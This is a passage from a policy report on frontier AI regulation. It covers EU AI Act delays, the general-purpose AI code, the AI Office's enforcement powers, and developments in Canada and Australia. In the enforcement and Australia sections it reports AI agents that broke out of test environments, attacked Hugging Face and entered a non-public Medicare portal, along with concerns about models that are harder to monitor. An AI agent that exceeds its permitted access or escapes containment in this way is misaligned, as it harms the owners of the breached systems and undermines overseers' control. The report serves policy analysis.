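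The delay has a lasting effect because the Act exempts systems already on the market, and whether a system is exempt depends on when its provider first sells it in the EU.

| First sale | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Exempt until the design changes significantly | The same |
| March 2027 | All duties from the first sale | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
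| March 2028 | All duties from the first sale | The same |

A tool first sold in March 2027 stays exempt after the delay ends. The lawmakers explained that the date of the first lawful sale applies to every later copy of the same "type and model". A provider that sells one copy in November 2027 can therefore sell the same design to new employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. Providers of tools designed for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no deadline for tools meant for private employers.

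Few software companies leave a product unchanged for years, so many will eventually lose the exemption, though it is uncertain when. Replacing the language model inside the tool might count as a significant change of design, but lawmakers gave no examples of such a change. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid any redesign, including one that would make a tool fairer. This problem is separate from the early releases that Sergey Lagodinsky had warned about.

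### Protection without standards

Shortly before the Commission published its plans, 127 civil society groups and trade unions warned in an open letter of the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They were criticising the whole digital package, including its changes to data protection law, and their description is too strong for the AI part alone. But their basic objection, that people lose protection, also applies there, because someone rejected by a biased tool in 2027 will have fewer safeguards than the original Act promised.

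A duty that starts in December 2027 will not protect an applicant in March 2027, and because of the exemption, it may not protect some applicants in 2029 either. This makes it hard to accept the Commission's claim that its proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights. The Commission reasoned that the proposal changed neither which systems the Act covers nor what their providers must do.

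The Commission's argument about standards is better. Without them, even a conscientious provider can't be sure the authorities will accept its tests for bias. Where a government has not appointed an authority, nobody checks whether providers comply. Enforcing the duties on time would have left careful companies with high legal bills without putting careless ones at much risk.

Still, harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can comply by other means. The Commission wrote that the delays could "jeopardise" the start of the rules and raise costs, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could comply. Some of the postponed duties, such as an employer's duty to tell applicants that it is using AI, hardly depend on standards. Lawmakers could have started such duties in August 2026 and postponed only the technical ones, or started all of them and held back fines for companies making an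 honest effort.

The Commission did not compare such alternatives. It published no impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". Parliament and the Council then chose another option, replacing the movable start date with a fixed one. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million, but its explanatory memorandum gives no figure for what applicants, borrowers or patients might lose.

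Standards bodies, national governments and the Commission were late, yet much of the burden falls on the people the Act was meant to protect. This would be easier to defend if the extra time were certain to produce the missing standards. After the Omnibus took effect, White & Case reported that many standards and guidelines were still in development, which supports Vera Lúcia Raposo's doubts about the delay. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after their sale, only three months before the Annex III duties begin. If the Commission and the standards bodies are late again, companies will be able to ask for another postponement on the same grounds.

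### What reaches frontier developers

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, although Mistral and the other signatories of the July 2025 letter had asked for that. Frontier developers benefit from the delay mainly when they act in a role other than model provider. If OpenAI sold its own tool for ranking job applicants, for example, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would get the same 16-month delay as any other provider of such a system.

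More often, a smaller company builds the tool on a frontier developer's model. That company then gets most of the relief, and the developer gets a little. The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus explicitly lists AI models among the things supplied and adds fines for violations, but for hiring tools it postpones the developer's duty until December 2027.

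They also let developers avoid a related duty. If a customer turns a developer's general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk system, the developer normally has to help the customer comply. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system should not be used this way. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough, since the exemption does not require the developer to enforce the restriction.

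The rule on marking directly affects frontier developers, because their products generate text and images. Developers with systems on the market before August 2026 gained four months to comply, and that period ended on 2 December. The delay benefited only those that had not yet marked their output.

In return, frontier developers face a stronger supervisor. The AI Office alone now enforces the Act for most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the main exceptions, which national authorities supervise. These include regulated products and systems used by police, border authorities and courts.

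The AI Office can demand documents about the systems it oversees, enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also fine companies and add a penalty for each day they continue to defy it. These powers help the office check whether a chatbot identifies itself as AI or an image generator marks its pictures as AI-generated. They are separate from the rules on severe risks from the underlying models.

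The Commission estimated that the new tasks in its proposal would take the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could transfer from other work. In the final law, lawmakers promised the AI Office "adequate resources" but set no number and left the funding to the ordinary budget procedure.

### The four questions

The Commission put more emphasis on competitiveness. In its proposal, it promised "innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act and presented the changes as part of making Europe "the AI continent". Parliament and the Council used similar language about innovation but gave practical reasons for the new dates. Neither institution renounced the Act's aims.

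The EU kept frontier developers' duties as makers of general-purpose models. It gave them four more months to mark the output of existing systems as AI-generated, weakened their duty to train staff, and delayed the date from which they must help the makers of high-risk systems. But they will then have to give those makers more help than originally planned, and can be fined if they don't.

The EU's AI Office now has the legal power to inspect and punish developers in areas where national authorities might have lacked the skill or willingness to do so, but how much it can do in practice depends on hiring. Governments were late in setting up many of the national authorities that should supervise other high-risk systems, and the Omnibus gives them more time.

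The postponement rewards lighter safeguards, as in the example of developers S and L, but mostly among companies that make or use systems such as hiring and credit-scoring tools. Frontier developers benefit only to the extent that they sell such systems or supply models for them. The law does not make the relief conditional on weak safeguards.

The liability directive might have affected frontier developers more, because easier lawsuits cost a careless company more than a careful one. But the Commission withdrew it while it was still a proposal, so there is no final text from which to estimate how much any developer saved.

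## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The EU postponed its duties for hiring tools and medical devices, but its rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. They have applied to developers since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. These rules do much of what Labour promised British voters, because they bind developers based on what their models can do, regardless of how customers use them.

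### Which models count

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Models with systemic risks have stricter rules. These risks come specifically from very advanced capabilities and could spread through the many products built on a model, causing widespread damage, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

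A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers added a substitute that developers can calculate. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

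By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in the model and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under the threshold. With twice as many weights, the model would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its developer would have to notify the Commission.

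The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

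### What Article 55 demands

Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU that may come from developing, selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
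- protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it with adequate cybersecurity.

Britain's planned cyber law would require reports only from the victims of attacks. Under the third duty, in Article 55, the developer must report too, if the Act covers the model at that stage. Lawyers disagree about whether it does.

### A framework that officials can check

Thirteen independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It spells out what vague words such as "adequate" might mean in practice. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The Seoul commitments had no such legal function. Developers that don't sign have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

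The drafters built the Safety and Security chapter around the kind of framework that companies had promised at Seoul. A signatory works through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers of increasing capability, estimates when its models will reach the next tier, and describes what it will do then. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.
2. It runs lighter tests while it develops the model and makes a full risk assessment before release, normally with outside evaluators.
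3. It decides, by criteria it has written down beforehand, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it must reduce it before going ahead.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model with its results and reasoning.
5. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days.

The AI Office can then compare a developer's framework with its report. For example, a framework might say that the developer will sell a model with expert-level hacking skills only to vetted customers. If the report shows that the model has those skills, and anyone with a credit card can use it, the developer has clearly violated its framework. Nobody was responsible for making that comparison under the Seoul commitments.

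However, developers still define the tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. A company can therefore set a lenient limit and stay within it. The AI Office can challenge that limit, but only if its staff understand the tests well enough to argue with the people who ran them.

### From draft to final code

The drafters published their first draft in November 2024 and their third in March 2025. The table compares those drafts with the final text on three disputed points.

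| | Drafts | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | November 2024: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation |
| Outside evaluation | March 2025: outside risk assessments, including tests of the model, before release, with exceptions | Outside tests of the model before release, with exceptions |
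| Internal use | November 2024: automated AI research is a risk in its own right | Automated AI research is one of many capabilities that may cause a risk |

The drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that signatories must assess. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final code partly addresses their objection. It does not name discrimination as a risk that every signatory must assess, but it requires signatories to follow a set procedure to look for further systemic risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights.

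The code's treatment of automated AI research matters more for frontier developers. They use AI to build better AI mostly internally, long before customers see the result, but the code ties its full assessment and report to release. AISI's directors cited automated AI research as a reason for alarm in November 2026, so the code's demotion of it looks worse now than it did in 2025.

The drafters kept outside evaluation in a narrower form. A signatory can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The drafters also dropped performance indicators, which officials could have used to measure whether a company kept each commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

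Companies had a say in these changes. Virkkunen recommended the final code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Those stakeholders also included academics and civil society groups, so her words don't necessarily mean that the code was written to suit companies. Some companies wanted these duties paused, but they did not get a pause. The drafters weakened less central parts of the code, probably in part to get companies to sign, and kept the parts that deal with the most severe risks.

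### Who signed

The day before the duties began, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories. The Commission's page lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The page does not list DeepSeek or Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It therefore has to prove in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It still had not signed when enforcement began, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

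Article 55 still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the voluntary code, and the European Commission cannot punish a company for declining to sign. Signing does bring some advantages. The Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories "increased trust", and the Commission has warned other developers to expect more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These advantages mildly reward developers for accepting stricter commitments, which is the opposite of what critics of the shift to innovation would predict.

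How mild they are depends on whether the Act itself requires outside testing. In November 2026 Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, a Portuguese news report. Article 55 requires evaluation, but only the code mentions outside testers. Meta could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are enough. If the Commission agreed, a developer could avoid the cost and embarrassment of outside tests by refusing the code.

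### Powers and fines

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily, much as AISI does. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had just turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once the office had its powers, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model.

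The office still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these fail, it can demand information, and a refusal can itself lead to a fine, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office can also demand access to the model for its own evaluation and order the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can go further and restrict the model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The Commons business committee wants Britain to have these powers to stop a model.

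According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Act's usual maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, also applies here. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
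| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The maximum fine would be 5% of a year's turnover for the smaller company and about eleven days' turnover for the larger one. Whether the fine deters a developer depends on how much the developer saves by breaking the rules. In the example of developers S and L, L saves 30 million a year by spending less on safeguards than the law requires. If L had a turnover of €300 million, the maximum fine would be half of one year's saving, so L would have more reason to fear losing the European market than the fine. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be 40 times that saving.

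Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline makes little difference at the frontier, where developers replace their models within months.

### Thirty-six people

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported a few days before these powers took effect that the unit using them would have 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counted everyone in the office who works on AI safety and reported 40. Both figures are well below the roughly 100 employees of AISI, which has no laws to enforce. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

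The comparison with AISI is a little unfair, since the EU's law puts much of the testing on developers and the office mainly checks their work. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also advise it, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work for developers can report violations through a secure whistleblowing tool, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office.

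Even so, 36 people is a very small staff for this job. The office has to read long technical reports from well-funded companies, talk to their engineers, repeat some of their tests and prepare decisions that can withstand a court challenge. It has to do most of this within weeks to affect a release.

### Requests and replies

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the summer's break-ins in late July, according to The Financial Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The break-ins gave the Commission a reason to use its enforcement powers just as they took effect. By 26 August it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train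 their models. They were a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

On 9 October the office's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked the most advanced developers whether they ran models in environments that the models could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission had also asked about outside evaluation and about monitoring how people use the models.

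On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

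Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. The word fairly describes officials asking questions, but it suggests a formal step that the Commission does not seem to have taken. In November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possibility. By 4 December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal investigation of a model provider under the Act, no order to change or withdraw a model, and no fine.

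Four months is a short time, since the Commission's cases under its other digital laws have often taken more than a year. The Commission is also generally willing to fine American companies. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commission had just announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets, while the Trump administration's criticism of European rules was growing.

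### Does the Act cover a laboratory test?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is also a legal obstacle for the Commission, because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The agents broke out during tests, and Constantin reported that lawyers consider such tests outside the Act because of this exclusion.

This reading fits the definition but is hard to reconcile with other parts of the law. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from "the development" of a model, which would mean very little if the duty began only at release. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so they have at least one duty before a model goes on sale. The exemption ends when a model reaches the market. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked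 Hugging Face was Sol, which Stan described as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it would struggle to argue that the model was only a prototype.

Internal models are the harder case. If the lawyers are right about them, a developer could run a very dangerous model in its own laboratory indefinitely, and the AI Office could not intervene until the developer decided to sell it. A model that can break into other companies' computers can do damage without being on sale. Courts may have to decide whether the rules cover internal models, unless lawmakers amend the definition first.

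### Calls for full enforcement

In November three AI safety organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked for full enforcement of the Act and the code, which would mean following up the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

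They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is the letter's best argument, because a developer calculates for itself whether it has passed 10²⁵ operations and runs most of the tests that go into its report. Officials who cannot check either have to take the company's word, as governments did after Seoul. The letter's claim that enforcement would benefit European companies is less certain, since Mistral, the best known of them, had asked for a pause.

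### The four questions

The Commission's statements became more mixed. Its enforcement announcement of August 2026 listed loss of control as a risk developers must address, and by October Virkkunen was asking whether models could break out of their test environments. But in November she also promised a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law, in the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. She evidently considers simplifying some rules compatible with enforcing others.

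The EU's new duties for frontier developers began on schedule in August 2025. Developers had no duties of this kind in the EU before then. This increase in duties is the best evidence against the claim that the EU gave up on AI safety in order to compete.

The Commission's legal powers have grown more than its practical capacity to use them. It can now demand access to models, which AISI can only request. If the US government asked developers to withhold a new model from the Commission, they would have to weigh that request against the risk of a European fine. But its unit of 36 people can examine only a few models closely, and the Commission has not yet shown that it will do more than ask questions. Developers therefore cannot yet tell whether a breach would lead to a €1.2 billion fine or only to further correspondence.

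No developer is known to have gained from lighter safeguards under these rules, and the code slightly favours companies that accept more safeguards. The main risk of rewarding lighter safeguards comes from incident reporting. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, report more of them and receive more questions from EU regulators, while one that barely monitors its agents can truthfully say it knows of none.

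## Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea

At the start of 2025, none of these four countries had a law in force that imposed safety duties on frontier developers. Canada and Australia had planned such laws but did not pass them. Japan and South Korea then brought in laws that mainly promote AI and require little of developers. All four governments talked a lot about growth, but they had no enacted duties to retreat from, unlike the EU, which postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Developers in Canada were as free after the bill failed as before, and South Korea's first law added new duties, though light ones.

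Companies may still have prepared for the planned laws. Canadian companies had more reason to than Australian ones, because the Canadian bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years. The Australian government had only published a consultation paper, and one option in the paper was to adapt existing laws instead of passing a general AI law.

### Canada's lapsed bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, as part of a larger bill that also dealt with privacy. AIDA would have applied to "high-impact" systems, a term the government intended to define later. A company responsible for such a system would have had to:

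- assess whether it could cause harm or biased results
- reduce those risks and check that its measures worked
- keep records and publish a plain description of the system
- notify the minister if the system caused significant harm or was likely to.

A court could have fined a company that broke these duties up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems. Critics complained that Parliament was voting on a law that did not define its main term, and that the official enforcing it would work for the minister who promoted the industry.

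The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended at his request. The policy changed a few months later, after Mark Carney won an election and made Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister. Solomon did not revive the bill. In June 2025 he said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should concentrate on the economic benefits. He also pointed out that neither the United States nor China wanted constraints. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) describes Canada as one of several countries that turned to the economic benefits of AI after President Trump took office.

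### After Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system and then human reviewers flagged it, but had not told the police. OpenAI said that what it knew at the time did not meet its threshold for a police referral (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). She had got around the ban with a second account.

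Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the national police, refer users in distress to local services and report on new systems for identifying dangerous users, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Solomon said Altman had also agreed to review old cases under the company's new standards.

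These promises were weaker than they seemed. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that they closely resembled a letter OpenAI had sent the week before, and that the company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm the review of old cases. Solomon had told the company to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", but he had no AI law to enforce. In April he said that Canada's AI Safety Institute could now see all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Reading a company's protocols helps in judging when it should call the police, but does not replace testing its models.

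AI Governance Lead (2026), a newsletter writer, connected Canada's lack of a binding AI law with the families' decision to sue OpenAI in California. AIDA would probably not have helped them. The government expected to spend at least two years writing regulations after the bill passed, so even if Parliament had passed it in January 2025, its duties would not have started until 2027. The bill would also have required companies to notify a minister of harm from an AI system, but not to warn the police about a customer.

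On 10 June 2026, Solomon's government did introduce a bill that comes closer to addressing the problem. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require chatbot companies to reduce harmful behaviour by their products, such as encouraging violence, direct users in a crisis to human help, and publish safety plans. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the companies. Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill a good first step but said its effect would depend on the details. Bruno wants Parliament to add duties to test safeguards and document serious failures.

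The bill was still before Parliament in late September. If it passes, OpenAI will have legal safety duties in Canada as the provider of ChatGPT. Those duties mostly concern what chatbots tell people, so they would do little about an agent that breaks into someone's computer.

### A board modelled on the one for banks

In September 2026 Carney proposed a Technology Stability Board, an international body to deal with that kind of danger. He took the idea from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. Solomon said the new board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned", meaning they did what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He discussed the board with ministers from the other G7 countries.

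The Financial Stability Board cannot enforce its recommendations. It relies on its members' own regulators, which can inspect, fine and close banks. A similar board for AI would lack this support in most countries, including Canada, because they have no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. If the AI board tested models before release, it would also go further than the Financial Stability Board, which leaves the inspection of individual banks to national authorities. The AI board would need access to the models, which developers or their home governments could refuse.

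President Trump has rejected any global scheme to control AI, so that refusal is likely for now. Canada has found more support elsewhere. At the UN, Carney and the leaders of countries including Finland, Germany and Norway signed a joint statement that proposed exploring an institution to set standards and "enable verification". Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reported that Solomon did not claim a leading role for Canada in these talks. When reporters asked, he pointed to laws at home and to Canada's C$150 million investment in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI. In November, the open letter that Uuk summarised called on EU leaders to back the board too.

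Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a different proposal from Anthropic that the United States loosen its competition rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. He thought this would let a few Silicon Valley companies set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them". An international board could avoid this problem because governments would set the standard, but it could also repeat the problem if it relied on the largest developers for expertise.

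By 3 December the board still did not exist. Days after an attack on Canadian government systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, Solomon said the board had become more urgent but would not say whether it was confirmed. He also announced C$2 million for the safety institute's cyber-defence research, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The national AI strategy had provided C$50 million for the institute, which examines existing AI. Canada has promised three times as much to LawZero for inventing safer AI.

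### Australia sets its guardrails aside

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. He also put forward three ways to make them law: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework that would amend those laws together, or passing a single AI Act. He said people wanted to know there were protections "if things go off the rails", according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*.

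The proposal went beyond uses such as hiring and lending. The paper also discussed loss of control and accidents involving AI agents, according to the advocacy page *Mandatory Guardrails*. Two months later, a Senate committee recommended an AI law that would classify general-purpose models as high-risk and so subject their developers to stricter testing and transparency requirements, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

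Husic lost his post after the 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. In the same month, 64 experts took part in such a check, and most found current law inadequate for all five threats they considered. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about the exercise, quotes its lead author, Greg Sadler, as saying that "no regulator is addressing the risks of general-purpose AI". He argued that the medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices, but nobody is responsible for a model that helps people carry out cyber-attacks.

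The Australian government published its National AI Plan in December 2025 and dropped the mandatory guardrails. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the government would rely on existing, "technology-neutral" laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, welcomed the plan because AI has so many uses that a single law covering them all would be hard to write. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist, replied that applying existing laws to AI agents was "like trying to regulate drones with road rules". The opposition complained that unions had written the plan (O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy, 2025, *Tim Ayres’ Early Christmas Present for the Unions*).

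The plan left the gap that Sadler had described, as did Britain's reliance on existing regulators. The Australian government still held its position in April 2026, when it told the Senate committee that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026).

The Australian government created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million. MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025) says the institute was to test emerging AI and begin work in early 2026. Its role was advisory, and it had no legal power to demand anything from developers.

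### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health. It got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

The delay in reporting caused more anger than the breach. OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in early September without hearing about it. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report based on Australian coverage. Albanese told the public later that month.

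On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that Altman had not known about the breach when he met Marles, although others in the company had. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

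His admission shows how incident reporting can favour developers that don't look for incidents. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for them, and had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Anthropic told the committee that it had looked for breaches of Australian government systems and found none. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic found none because of better safeguards, different uses of its agents or a less thorough search.

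OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quotes Kwon as saying that society's representatives should make more decisions "so we are not making all these decisions". Companies that already report breaches have good reason to support such a law, since it would require their competitors to report them too.

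OpenAI seems unlikely to face legal consequences for the breach. The police told the committee they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a HeadTopics news digest, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Hacking offences generally depend on intent, and OpenAI says nobody intended its agent to enter the portal.

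### A regulator after all

The government had started to return to regulation before it knew about the breach. On 7 July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a speech that safety was "not the brake on opportunity but the enabler" (MLex, *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler*, 2026). On 15 July Albanese announced a national AI framework and said that getting it right would make Australia more attractive to investors (Computer Weekly). Five days later, ministers published their safety priorities, which included a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform and safety at work, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

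Lander & Rogers, a law firm, described these plans as narrower than the 2024 guardrails. The plans mostly concerned consumers and workers. The Australian safety institute's first publication, in August, did cover the risks that arise when AI agents from different organisations interact (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, 2026). An agent had already entered the Medicare portal by then, but neither the institute nor the government knew.

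The Medicare breach turned the government's attention to frontier developers. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* sets out what every frontier company operating in Australia would have to do:

- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment
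- let independent experts evaluate its models
- disclose incidents of rogue behaviour rapidly.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties". Because the duties would apply to "all stages", they would probably cover the kind of internal test that European lawyers consider outside the AI Act. Their force would depend on a company's wish to do business in Australia, which has less leverage than the EU because its market is much smaller.

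The government will also consider a new crime of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

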